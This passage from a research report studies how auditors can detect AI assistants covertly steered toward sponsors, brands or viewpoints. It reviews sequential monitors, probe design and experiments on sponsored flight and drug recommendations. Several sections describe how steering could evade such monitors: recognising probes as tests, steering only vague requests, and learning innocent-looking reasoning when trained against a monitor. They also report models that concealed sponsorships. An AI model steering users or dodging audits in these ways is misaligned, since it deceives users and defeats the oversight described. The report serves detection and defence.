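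Control questions can raise false alarms and can miss real manipulation. An innocent update to how the assistant weighs price against comfort may change its answers to them. An adversary may also steer only vague requests, for which many hotels are reasonable, and leave clear comparisons alone, so stable control answers are weak evidence of honesty.

The auditor should also keep the probes secret, because a developer who knows them can give clean answers to those questions alone. Ariq and Shahid withhold their check items from the process that proposes updates, but point out that every acceptance or rejection still reveals something about them. Public alarms could leak information about an auditor's probes in the same way. Replacing the probes regularly limits the leak, but new questions have no baseline. The auditor could write twelve sets of questions at the start, record the assistant's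 answers to all of them, and use a different set each month. This takes far more work at the start of the audit, and some questions will go out of date before the auditor uses them. It also doesn't help if the assistant can recognise probes in general.

Keeping the false-alarm setting γ secret is less important. An adversary who doesn't know γ may choose a shift that does less damage than the worst one, but the maximum of about 310,000 extra recommendations is already calculated for an adversary who knows γ.

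### Several detectors together

Different patterns of steering need different detectors. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) reports an experiment with the language model GPT-2 that produced alarms in all runs with a sudden change, two thirds of runs with a gradual change and one third of runs with a change that came and went. These rates are rough, since only 5 of 15 separate runs with a sudden change on the same data produced alarms.

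Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang (2018), in *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid*, combined three detectors to protect a simulated power grid from false meter readings. They used a version of CUSUM to detect lasting changes, a Shewhart test to detect brief large ones, and a third test to check whether the size of the gaps between predicted and actual readings over the last 80 time steps still followed the distribution expected without an attack. The system raised an alarm as soon as any of the three did. For the smallest false readings they tried, the average detection delay was 39.5 time steps, compared with 48.0 for their CUSUM alone at the same false-alarm rate.

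For larger false readings, the combination was slightly slower than CUSUM alone, because the extra detectors added false alarms. At some settings, it also missed almost as many intermittent attacks as CUSUM alone, because Kurt and colleagues had set the Shewhart test's threshold very high to avoid false alarms.

Helm and colleagues suggest running a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM together, since an attack that evades one may not evade the other. This probably narrows an adversary's options, but if both use the same rolling baseline, a slow enough change will shift that baseline and trigger neither. Combining a fast detector on a rolling baseline with a slow one on a fixed baseline seems more useful. The auditor could treat alarms from the fast detector as urgent and review those from the slow one every few months.

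### A baseline that was already steered

None of these comparisons helps if the steering began before the audit, since the auditor would record the steered share as normal. Lonkar's bound limits how far later versions can move from the first reference, but it does not show that the first reference was good. Helm and colleagues note that an adversary who is active during the reference period can also influence the scale on which the monitor measures later behaviour.

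The auditor then needs a standard that doesn't come from the assistant's own past. The name-swapping test used to investigate alarms can provide one if the two hotels are equally good, cost the same, and have their names swapped in half of the probes. An assistant that ignores the names should choose group A half the time, whatever it did on launch day. If it chooses group A 55% of the time, about 900 independent probes would put the result three standard errors above 50%.

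This test measures a preference for group A's name. That preference is not always steering, because group A may have earned a reputation for something the descriptions omit, such as clean rooms or easy refunds. Repeating the test with other well-regarded groups can show whether group A gets special treatment, but someone who knows the hotels still has to judge whether group A deserves it.

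## Experiments on which features of answers to monitor

In the hotel example, the auditor monitors one feature, whether an answer names hotel group A. This works if the auditor already suspects group A and the steering produces extra mentions. But an assistant can also favour a hotel by leaving out its price, by praising it more warmly than its rivals, or by bringing it up after the user has chosen another. In several experiments, researchers have deliberately steered models and measured which parts of the answers changed and by how much.

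### Brands, prices and omissions

Wu and colleagues built a system similar to the travel assistant. Their models booked flights for a company that earned a commission from a few airlines, and the system prompt encouraged the models to favour those airlines without ordering them to. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so a model's existing preference for certain airlines could not explain the results. They tested 23 models, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

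In the simplest test, the model recommended one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended it more than half the time. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

An unsteered assistant has little reason to recommend a similar flight at twice the price, so the normal rate of such recommendations should be close to zero. This makes the feature very sensitive, because a rate near zero varies less by chance. A rise from 2% to 7% gives about five times as much evidence per probe as a rise from 20% to 25%.

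The auditor can also record how much more the recommended option costs than the best one. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) replicated the flight test with a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and another at $500 to $700. The ten open models it tested recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time on average, so users who followed the advice would overpay by an average of about $350 per trip. The auditor can use this measure without knowing who pays whom, but needs probes in which the options are equally good, since expensive hotels are often better.

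In another test by Wu and colleagues, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Most models often brought up the sponsored flight anyway. The table shows how the models behaved when they mentioned it. Each model has a range because results varied across reasoning settings and types of user.

| Model | Described the sponsored flight more favourably | Concealed the price | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
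|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 93–97% | 0% | 35–38% |
| GPT-5.1 | 18–51% | 0–9% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3–34% | 0% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0–4% | 0% | 95–100% |
| GPT-4o | 33–47% | 9–68% | 29–56% |

Since the sponsors were chosen at random, a neutral model would describe the sponsored flight more favourably at most half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast almost always did, but it usually disclosed the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus hardly ever praised the sponsored flight and almost never disclosed the sponsorship. A monitor that tracked only one of these features would have missed one of the two models. A fact-checker would have missed both, because Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about cost, flight time or stopovers from any model.

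Missing prices seem a poor feature to monitor in newer models, because most of these models nearly always gave prices. Undisclosed sponsorship is common, but an outside auditor can recognise it only after learning that a sponsorship exists.

The size of a commission may also be a poor guide. Wu and colleagues varied the commission and the user's wealth, then fitted this model to the choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = a + b × (cheaper price − sponsored price) / user's wealth + c × commission in dollars.

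Here a is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor, b is its sensitivity to the user's costs, and c is its sensitivity to the company's income. Most models had a high a and a positive b, but c was inconsistent, perhaps partly because some models already recommended the sponsor nearly every time. An auditor who checks whether the highest-paying hotels gain the most could therefore find nothing, so it is safer to compare hotels that pay with hotels that don't.

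When an assistant gives a list, the auditor can compare each product's position with an independent ranking. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review, cites a study in which assistants recommending AI products ranked their own maker's products about 0.2 places higher than benchmarks justified. If a product's position typically varies by two places from list to list, an auditor would need about 900 lists for a bias that small to be three standard errors from zero. The review also cites a test in which code-writing models silently replaced a service that the user had specified. Replacements and omissions like these are easier to monitor, because the auditor can write probes that name the options and count how often the assistant leaves one out.

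### Large shifts behind a small average

*Ad-verse Effects*, a study of drug advertisements by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* on November 11, 2026. Shryock (2026) explains in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that the researchers gave 33 cases written by physicians to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each case appeared either alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% with it.

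If an assistant's answers shifted by that much, a CUSUM with one false alarm per million answers would need about 280 answers to detect it. But the shift varied widely around this average. In four combinations of model and case, the share went from 0% to 100%. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French summary, the advertisement added more than 20 points for each of the three Gemini models and 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's models, and had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models.

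Suppose an auditor sends the 33 cases in rotation and an advertiser flips one of them from 0% to 100%. The overall share rises from 35% to 38%, which a single chart would take roughly 3,400 probes to detect. With a separate chart for each case, four answers to the flipped case would be enough, or about 130 probes in all, even with thresholds strict enough to keep the same overall rate of false alarms. Separate charts are slower to detect small shifts spread evenly across all the cases, so the auditor should keep the overall chart too.

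The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs, so a monitor that looked for such recommendations would have had little to report. The models' stated confidence also stayed the same. In free-text answers, the models mentioned the advertisement only 29.9% of the time.

However, answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% in other answers. An auditor who has a sponsor's marketing copy could therefore search the assistant's answers for the claims in that copy. This might also work against the planted memories that Microsoft found, some of which contained whole passages of marketing copy.

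A high share for one brand doesn't show steering by itself. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's press release *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026) describes about 880,000 drug recommendations by five models. For a given disease and active ingredient, the models' first choice was the same product in 97.5% of cases on average, although several products were available. The models also tended to prefer original brands to generics. Training could produce these preferences without any payment. An auditor can detect a rise more easily in a product that is almost never recommended, because one that already gets 97.5% of recommendations has almost no room to rise.

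### How the wording of a probe changes the answer

Maier and colleagues also tried changing what the user asks. When the user first requested a neutral comparison table, in a prompt of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words), the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten open models and from 53.0% to zero for two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

This is good for users, but it can mislead auditors. Auditors tend to write careful questions that ask for prices and comparisons, and these models behaved best on such questions. A monitor built from them could detect nothing while people who type "find me a flight to Mumbai" get the sponsored flight half the time. Probes should be worded the way ordinary users write, and the wording should stay the same from month to month. The wording of the sponsor's instruction seems to matter less, since Wu and colleagues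 found no significant difference when they tried two other phrasings of the system prompt.

The auditor could use the effect by sending each hotel question in two versions, one plain and one that asks for a table first. If group A has opened forty good hotels, its share should rise in both versions. If its share rises only in the plain version, steering becomes a more likely explanation. Because a table draws attention to prices, the two versions may differ even with an honest assistant, so the auditor should look for a change in the gap between them.

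Faults in the software that scores the answers can also produce large shifts in the measured rates. In their first attempt, Maier and colleagues gave one judge model too little space to finish its reasoning. It returned blank verdicts, and the rate of sponsored recommendations appeared to be 4.7% instead of around 65%. In another version, the judge had access to the tested model's private reasoning and, because the word "sponsoring" appeared there, scored the sponsorship as disclosed to the user. Concealment appeared to be 3%, whereas Wu and colleagues had found about 96%. Fixing either fault mid-audit would set off every alarm.

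Text searches are simpler but also make errors. Maier and colleagues searched for payday lenders' names and related phrases to measure how often models promoted these lenders to people in financial trouble. The search wrongly counts answers that warn against a lender as promotion. They read 30 random replies and estimated this error at below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish that, because the true error rate could be almost 10% even if none of the 30 was wrong.

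### Tone, stance and distance between texts

A developer might want an assistant to favor a political party or religion rather than a product, and the answers may then contain no particular word to search for. A judge model can rate the stance of each answer, but Maier and colleagues report that such judges agree with people much less on interpretive questions than on factual ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the best judge scored about 0.65 to 0.70 on factual questions and below 0.20 on more interpretive ones.

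Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, avoid judging the stance at all. They adapt a test that Levin and colleagues designed to find out whether two chatbots use the same system prompt. It works as follows:

- Ask the assistant a few general questions on a topic, several times each, and save the answers. Repeat this at a later date.
- Convert every answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists.
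- Average the embeddings for each date and calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.
- For each question, shuffle the old and new answers together, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the similarity. Do this many times.

The test reports a change if fewer than 5% of the random splits give a similarity as low as the real split does. Shuffling within each question matters because answers about abortion and taxes differ far more from each other than steered and honest answers to the same question do.

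Kröger and Barkett compared neutral system prompts with prompts that made the model a believer in a religion or a conspiracy theory. The conspiracy prompt included an instruction not to mention these beliefs, and the questions in that version covered politics in general. They also ran a test based on Grok 4's real system prompt. Across all seven combinations of model and experiment, the method detected 444 of 454 changed prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 196 unchanged pairs.

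Those are excellent results from a handful of questions that GPT-4o wrote, but each change was sudden and gave the model a completely different outlook. A small commercial shift would be harder to detect this way. If 5% of the travel assistant's answers switch from another hotel to group A, the average embedding moves by only 5% of the distance between the two kinds of answer, while ordinary variation in wording remains. Counting mentions of the hotel's name discards most of that variation.

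The test also doesn't show which way the answers have changed, and a friendlier tone or a new habit of using bullet points changes the embeddings too. To measure a particular stance, the auditor could collect answers from models instructed to argue for the position and from models instructed to argue against it, then record where each new answer falls on the line between the two groups. The auditor would have to validate this score before using it, as with any judge. Repeating the original test every week requires a stricter threshold or one of the sequential rules.

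### Calibrating a set of probes

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests a set of probes the way a laboratory tests a scale before relying on it, by weighing the same object twice and then weighing objects of known weight. Kaplan ran the equivalent checks on two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which answers without that step. The study examined behaviour related to safety rather than sales, but an auditor could use the same method for hotels.

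The main probes were 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would decline resources it did not need, and 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question had six paraphrases. Another 35 probes were harmful requests that the model should refuse. A separate language model classified the replies.

Every version of a model answered the same probes, and Kaplan compared the answers probe by probe so that differences in question difficulty didn't add noise. Answers to six paraphrases of one question tend to agree, so Kaplan counted each question once when calculating the uncertainty. Treating the paraphrases as independent would have understated the variance by a factor of up to three.

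Kaplan first ran a null test in which each of 40 model versions and settings answered all the probes twice, so any difference between the two runs had to be noise. On self-interest, the runs typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Readings of one unchanged model on different servers also varied by up to 3 points, although these differences were no longer significant after Kaplan set aside replies that took no position. An outside auditor cannot choose the server, so a one-point shift in a hotel's share might be due only to a change of server.

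The smallest drift that the probes can detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning and 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning, whose answers varied more. Halving those figures would take four times as many questions. The classifier caused only 2% to 16% of the variability, so adding questions would help more than improving the classifier. High error rates like those that Srivastav and colleagues measured matter less for detecting drift, provided they stay constant. A classifier that catches 90% of steered answers and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would shrink every shift by 15% but would not create a false one.

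### Drift that an overall score or reasoning can hide

Kaplan created drift of known strength by training the models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Kaplan always compared these models with versions trained on correct answers to the same questions, because even harmless training changes a model. Training Llama on only correct answers reduced its refusals of harmful requests by 19 points.

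A preliminary run covered seven kinds of behaviour. After fully harmful training, the overall share of good answers fell by only 2.6 points, well within the noise, but the share on self-interest fell by about 18 points. When Kaplan wrote new questions on self-interest and tested again, the fall was 12 points, still clearly real. A smaller fall was likely in the second test, since Kaplan had picked self-interest because its first result was large.

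A travel assistant's overall quality score could hide steering in the same way. If only its answers about hotels in Rome change, and they make up 2% of the test, a 20-point drop in their score lowers the overall score by 0.4 points.

Qwen's reasoning was more surprising. The table shows the percentage-point drop in the share of good answers on self-interest, compared with the version trained on correct advice.

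| Harmful share of the training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 5 | not tested |
| 50% | 1 | 15 | not tested |
| 75% | 1 | 30 | 19 |
| 90% | 9 | 36 | 27 |
| 100% | 12 | 43 | 31 |

With reasoning on, no drift was detectable up to 75%, even though the same model had drifted far when tested with reasoning off. About 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off, reduced the drift at 75% from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to hide some of the drift, but less of it, and this result is less certain.

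The model does not seem to have been concealing bad intentions, since Kaplan found misaligned reasoning followed by a good answer in under 2% of replies. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning lets the model's original safety training take effect. Reasoning also pushed every version close to a perfect score, which leaves less room for differences, but this could not account for a gap of 30 points.

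The result comes from one small reasoning model, with one training run for most doses, and nobody knows whether a trained preference for a hotel would behave the same way. It is still a good reason to send probes at every reasoning setting available to users and chart each setting separately. Reasoning does not always protect users. In the flight test by Wu and colleagues, it raised sponsored recommendations to well-off users by about 17.5 points.

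A developer can also monitor the model's internal activity. Kaplan used published code to measure how far this activity had moved in a direction associated with seeking power. When 75% of the data was harmful, the measurement had covered 71% of its full shift, although the model's answers with reasoning turned on had not changed. However, training on correct advice had moved the measurement about twice as far as the harmful content then did, so used alone it would raise many alarms over harmless updates.

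Outsiders can look for a cruder sign of change, which is how often the model uses up its allowed length before answering. The original Qwen almost never did this, but after training on correct advice it did so at least once on 30% of probes, and after harmful training on 40%. Features such as answer length take almost no effort to record. An auditor can use them to detect that somebody has updated the model, but not to tell whether the update is bad for users.

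### Probes or real conversations

With probes, the auditor can hold the questions constant or vary one detail at a time. In the flight test, models recommended the sponsored option 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% to those who seemed poor. Probes with no personal details could miss steering aimed at well-off users, so the auditor should send matched versions that differ only in the user's job or income.

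The auditor has to think of the details in advance, but real conversations include planted memories, long exchanges and questions that no auditor would invent. The company that runs the assistant can score all of these conversations, whereas an outsider usually has to rely on volunteers who donate theirs. The volunteers may differ from other users, and the results can shift as volunteers join or leave.

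Users also have good reasons not to want an auditor to read their questions. For simple features, nobody outside the company needs the text. The company can compute a yes-or-no score for each answer and release daily totals with random noise added, so that the totals reveal almost nothing about any one person. With a million answers a day, the number that name group A varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 400. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 100 would raise this to only 412. For a narrow topic with 1,000 answers a day, the standard deviation from chance is about 13, and the same noise would hide almost any steering. Each daily release also reveals a little more about regular users, so a long series of releases needs more noise. Outsiders still have to trust that the company counted honestly.

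The assistant may also recognise probes as tests. Two judge models rated Kaplan's probes 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like tests. Answers to the questions that looked most like tests did not drift less than the others, and the condition in which Qwen's reasoning mentioned testing most often, on 75% of probes, produced no drift. Recognition therefore probably did not distort these results. However, Kaplan did not test a model that hides its behaviour on purpose. Kaplan cites research in which others trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, and an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

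An assistant can delay an alarm even if it recognises only some of the auditor's probes. Suppose the travel assistant suddenly starts naming group A in 25% of its answers to users, but recognises half of the probes and answers those as before. The auditor sees a share of 22.5% and needs about 3,400 probes instead of 1,070 to detect the change. If the assistant recognises nine probes in ten, the auditor sees 20.5%, and the alarm takes 44 days instead of about one. If it recognises every probe, the auditor sees no change and cannot detect the manipulation with any number of probes.

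Kaplan suggests drawing probes unpredictably from real use. With users' permission, an auditor could take real questions, change the identifying details and keep the typing mistakes. A company can also compare its assistant's answers to probes with its answers to similar questions from users. If group A's share rises in the answers to users but not in the answers to probes, either the probes match users' questions less closely than the company thought or the assistant responds differently to tests.

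### Criteria for a feature

A monitored feature should be tied to somebody's gain. The share of recommendations that go to hotels paying a commission qualifies, because hotels profit when the assistant recommends them. Embedding distance and answer length aren't tied to anyone's gain, so a change in either is a reason to investigate but poor grounds for an accusation. If the auditor can't find out which hotels pay commissions, the best substitute is the amount users would overpay by following the recommendations.

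The feature should also stay stable when nothing changes, which the auditor can check with a null test like Kaplan's, but it is useful only if steering can move it. Kaplan also had a judge rate replies from 1 to 7. The ratings added little to the yes-or-no labels because 97% of replies from the correct-advice version of Qwen with reasoning already had the top score.

The hardest criterion to meet is that an assistant should not be able to pass the monitor's checks while still steering users. Disclosure of sponsorship fails this criterion badly. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose sponsored titles, so an assistant could disclose everything and still steer. A judge's score is vulnerable if the developer can train the assistant against the judge. Kaplan cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues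 in which a model lost reward whenever a monitor caught misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and kept misbehaving.

Bias in the assistant's final recommendation is harder to disguise, since a sponsor gains little unless users book its hotels. An assistant could still name the same hotels as often as before but describe the sponsor's more warmly. For the travel assistant, it therefore seems best to track which hotel it finally recommends in response to ordinary questions, how much extra users would pay if they followed its choice between two equally good hotels, and how often it drops or replaces a hotel that the user asked for. A monthly embedding test could look for changes that these measures don't cover.

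## Experiments with sequential monitors on language-model outputs

Most of the detection delays so far come from formulas or simulated data, but several researchers have also run sequential monitors on text from language models. Nearly all of them studied sudden changes, so their results don't establish how well a monitor would detect slow steering. The results do show roughly how many answers a monitor needs in practice and what goes wrong when an auditor moves it to a new model.

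### Comparing a changed model with the original

An auditor who can still run the old version of an assistant can send every question to both versions. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a betting test on this idea. An automatic rater scores both answers between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity, and a small neural network bets on how the scores will differ. Each pair of answers multiplies the bettor's wealth by

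(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε

where φ is the network's output, which always stays between −½ and ½, and ε is a tolerance that the auditor chooses. The network learns only from earlier pairs, so it never sees the scores it is about to bet on. As in other betting tests, raising an alarm at 20 times the starting wealth limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

Dividing by e^ε slightly reduces the bettor's money with each pair. When ε is 0, there is no reduction, and the test checks for any difference between the versions. With a larger ε, the bettor can make money in the long run only if the versions differ by more than the tolerance.

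In the main experiment, Richter and colleagues trained three open chat models on 50,000 harmful answers and saved each model at ten stages. The test detected the change in almost 80% of runs within 2,000 prompts, even for the saved versions of Llama 3 8B that differed least from the original. It needed only hundreds of prompts for versions that differed more. When it compared the original model with itself, it raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs.

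Richter and colleagues also repeated an ordinary significance test after every batch of answers. It gave false alarms in 2 of 24 runs for two of the three models, while the betting test gave them in 1 of 24 runs for one model and in none for the other two. A difference of one or two runs is weak evidence. Li found a much larger difference, with repeated significance tests giving false alarms in 75% of unchanged streams on the first dataset and 67% on the second.

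The tolerance was hard to set. For an audit of translation quality, Richter and colleagues allowed as much change as Llama 3 8B showed when its prompt included a few worked examples. The test then distinguished Llama from Aya-23-8B, a much better translator, in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 samples. When they repeated the audit with the larger Llama 3 70B and Aya-23-35B, the test found no difference in ten runs of up to 600 samples, although Aya's average translation score was about 55% higher. Worked examples alone had raised the larger Llama's score almost to Aya's level, so the tolerance covered nearly the whole gap between the two models.

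An auditor of the travel assistant could make the same mistake. In the flight test by Maier and colleagues, first asking for a comparison table cut sponsored recommendations from 47% to 1%. If the auditor treated this wording effect as normal variation, the tolerance would permit almost any amount of steering. It seems safer to base the tolerance on how much harm to users is acceptable.

A strict tolerance can instead raise alarms about changes that nobody intended. Richter and colleagues set the tolerance ε to the difference produced by changing the sampling settings, then tested five versions of Llama that they had trained on unrelated tasks such as mathematics and translation. The test detected a change in toxicity for all five in every run. These alarms were correct, but nobody had tried to make the models more toxic.

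This kind of test compares new answers with a fixed baseline, which an auditor needs to detect slow steering. It requires access to the old version, which a developer can keep running, but an outsider would have to save its answers to a large set of probes beforehand. The ten saved stages form a gradual path from the original model to a harmful one, but Richter and colleagues tested each stage separately. Their results therefore show how many samples are needed to recognise a given stage, not how long detection would take while a model is gradually changing.

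### Changes that affect only some answers

Richter and colleagues warn that their test is not designed for isolated changes, such as a backdoor triggered only by a rare phrase. Li's experiments suggest that a monitor that pools all outputs can also miss much less extreme cases.

Li built streams of 1,200 assistant answers and, after item 300, replaced the answers to creative requests with less helpful ones. A cheap judge scored every answer, but its scores did not reflect this decline, and a more expensive judge scored a sample. A single monitor for helpfulness across all topics never detected a mild decline, even when the expensive judge scored 30% of the answers. Li then ran a separate betting test for each combination of topic and quality, with thresholds that allowed at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm. These tests identified the decline in 41 of 60 streams, and in 56 of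 60 on a second dataset, which consisted of summaries. They raised no false alarms in 60 unchanged streams on either dataset.

The misses suggest that 900 answers after a change may be too few to detect it. If a sixth of the questions are creative and the expensive judge scores 30% of the answers, it scores only about 45 of the creative answers, which are the ones that got worse.

Li also compared the betting test with the calibrated relative of CUSUM on a second dataset. On the first dataset, the betting test detected the switch to a more lenient judge in 97% of streams and the CUSUM relative in 8%. On the second, the figures were 83% and 40%. To detect a large artificial shift, the betting test took 120 items and the CUSUM relative 295 on the first dataset, but 140 and 165 on the second. The betting test did better each time, but the size of its advantage seems to depend heavily on the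 data.

### Letting the monitor learn what to look for

Richter and Li both chose the score before monitoring began. An auditor who doesn't know what form the steering will take might prefer a monitor that learns which feature to track. But a monitor that selects its feature after seeing the data can always find some pattern in the noise.

Zhou and colleagues avoid this by making the monitor commit itself before each new text arrives. It does the following:

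- Estimate when a change would most likely have happened, and split the past texts into "before" and "after".
- Train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart.
- Bet that the next text will look like the "after" group.

The bettor's return is the classifier's score for the new text minus its average score for 30 calibration texts, which the auditor set aside before monitoring. Total wealth follows the same rule as in Shin and colleagues' change detector, with 1 + 0.5 × return as the multiplier.

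If nothing has changed, a new text is no more likely to score highly than a calibration text, so a bettor who relies on a pattern learned from noise makes no profit on average. This is true only if the classifier never trains on the calibration texts. Otherwise it could memorise them and score them lower than any new text, and the bettor would profit even though nothing had changed.

The guarantee is only approximate, but in simulations the mean time to false alarm was at least as long as intended in every setting except one, which combined 10 calibration texts with a target of 10,000 observations. Zhou and colleagues did not test longer targets, so 30 texts may not be enough for an auditor who wants one false alarm per million probes.

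In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned the atmosphere jumped from 52% to 88% after 50 reviews. The monitors that learned their feature detected the change faster than those with a fixed one. The fastest of these was the monitor described earlier that uses yes-or-no questions, and it soon selected the right question. It was only slightly slower than a monitor that was given the true average difference between the old and new reviews.

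A fixed monitor was surprisingly slow even though its designers knew the right topic. They had described the topic in a sentence and measured how closely each review's embedding matched that sentence, but the match was poor. An auditor who writes "promotes hotel group A" and measures similarity to that phrase could have the same problem.

The hospital notes described earlier were the only text from a language model. People had written the restaurant reviews, and two other tests used photographs of birds. Each stream of hospital notes contained 100 from before the update and 150 from after it. On these notes, the monitors that used embeddings detected the change faster than the question-based monitor, probably because the update had changed the notes' whole structure. Averaging the wealth of both kinds of monitor worked well in all the experiments. Zhou and colleagues checked for false alarms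 on unchanged streams of reviews and photographs, but not of hospital notes. They also did not run the question-based monitor on unchanged streams, and instead argue that it uses the same betting rules as the monitors they checked.

A jump from 52% to 88% gives about forty times as much evidence per text as a rise from 20% to 25%. With a small shift, the monitor would have to find the right feature among many that vary by chance, and it could spend a long time betting on the wrong ones. Model fees for the questions were $2.26 for a typical stream of 350 reviews and $13.59 for a stream of 250 hospital notes. For the travel assistant, a learning monitor seems more useful as a backup for unexpected changes than as a replacement for counting hotel names.

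### Monitoring a single answer

A company might want an alarm while a model is still producing a faulty answer. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, tested whether CUSUM can raise one when the model starts making things up. Each stream was the tokens of one answer, with 33 measurements per token, such as the probability the model had assigned to it. Human annotators had marked where hallucinations began in 943 of the 2,700 test answers, and Itkin did not induce them.

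Itkin estimated that the 33 measurements together give a KL divergence of about 3.5 per token. With one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens, the theoretical minimum delay is therefore about log(100)/3.5, or 1.3 tokens. This figure is rough because the formula is meant for much rarer false alarms, and another way of estimating the divergence gives 1.6 tokens. The real detectors, with thresholds set to the same false-alarm rate, were much slower.

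| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with normal distributions | about 41 tokens | not given |
| Linear score, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear score, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| CUSUM on a recurrent network's score | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The CUSUM in the top row took 41 tokens because it assumed that the 33 measurements were independent and normally distributed, and both assumptions were false. This made its log-likelihood ratios wrong, so the running sum accumulated noise along with the evidence. Adding more measurements made the problem worse because each one introduced more error. The hotel example avoids this problem because a yes-or-no score requires estimating only one probability.

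A better score accounted for about two thirds of the reduction in delay from 30.8 to 11.5 tokens, and adding up the evidence saved another 4.5 tokens. The best detector's delay was still about nine times the minimum. Its score captured only 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token, which by itself would raise the minimum delay to 5.9 tokens. Itkin attributes the remaining factor of two to the alarm coming too early for the formula's long-run averages to apply.

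These delays leave out the onsets the detectors missed, which were the majority. If each miss counts as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, the average delay is 56 to 66 tokens. The false-alarm limit was also so loose that a completely faithful answer of typical length, about 120 tokens, would set off about one false alarm. The average hallucinated passage lasted only 11 tokens, so even a successful alarm would often come as the passage was ending.

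*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses CUSUM on a similar scale to find the step at which a model's reasoning turns from uncertain to confident. This approach is less suited to detecting steering, because a single steered answer may contain nothing unusual.

### Thresholds that fail on another model

A whole conversation gives a monitor more data than a single answer, but still not much. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested whether a monitor could warn that a long conversation was going wrong. Each conversation had 100 turns, and in each turn a simulated user reported events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and asked a question with an exact answer. Three models each completed 30 conversations, 12 with questions of constant difficulty and 18 with difficulty that changed on a schedule. Şenol counted a change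 as caught if an alarm came within 33 turns, and aimed for false alarms in at most 5% of the constant-difficulty conversations.

When the models could see the whole conversation so far, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions remained easy. The decline began before the monitor had a reference period. Accuracy also fell in the conversations meant to define normal behaviour, so most versions of the accuracy monitor had no threshold that met the 5% target. Monitors of other features detected at most 11% of the scheduled changes.

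Şenol then replaced the conversation with a verified summary of the current state, which prevented the collapse. Şenol took the monitoring rules from experiments with GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A CUSUM on the average accuracy over 20 turns detected 6 of 18 changes with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A threshold rule on logical coherence, which measures whether consecutive reasoning steps contradict each other, detected 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma. But it also raised alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations in which the difficulty never changed.

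The early collapse cannot explain these failures, because the summaries had removed it. A long warm-up partly caused them. The CUSUM needed 20 turns to form its first average and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40. In 12 of the 18 changing conversations, the difficulty first changed at turn 34.

In a later audit, Şenol compared each turn with a fixed baseline from turns 1 to 30, again using thresholds from GPT-4o-mini. This CUSUM caught 14 of 18 changes with Llama and 15 with Gemma, so removing the warm-up prevented many misses. However, the thresholds still did not transfer to Llama, where the CUSUM raised false alarms in 3 of 12 constant conversations, compared with none for GPT-4o-mini.

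It also monitored accuracy, which requires an answer key that a company would not have for real conversations. The same method applied to coherence, which needs no key, detected 5 changes with Llama and 8 with Gemma, and its alarms usually came later than those for accuracy. Some measures of quality improved as accuracy fell. In the full conversations, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy dropped from 61% to 8% while its repeated answers to the same question became more alike, which a monitor for erratic behaviour would have registered as an improvement.

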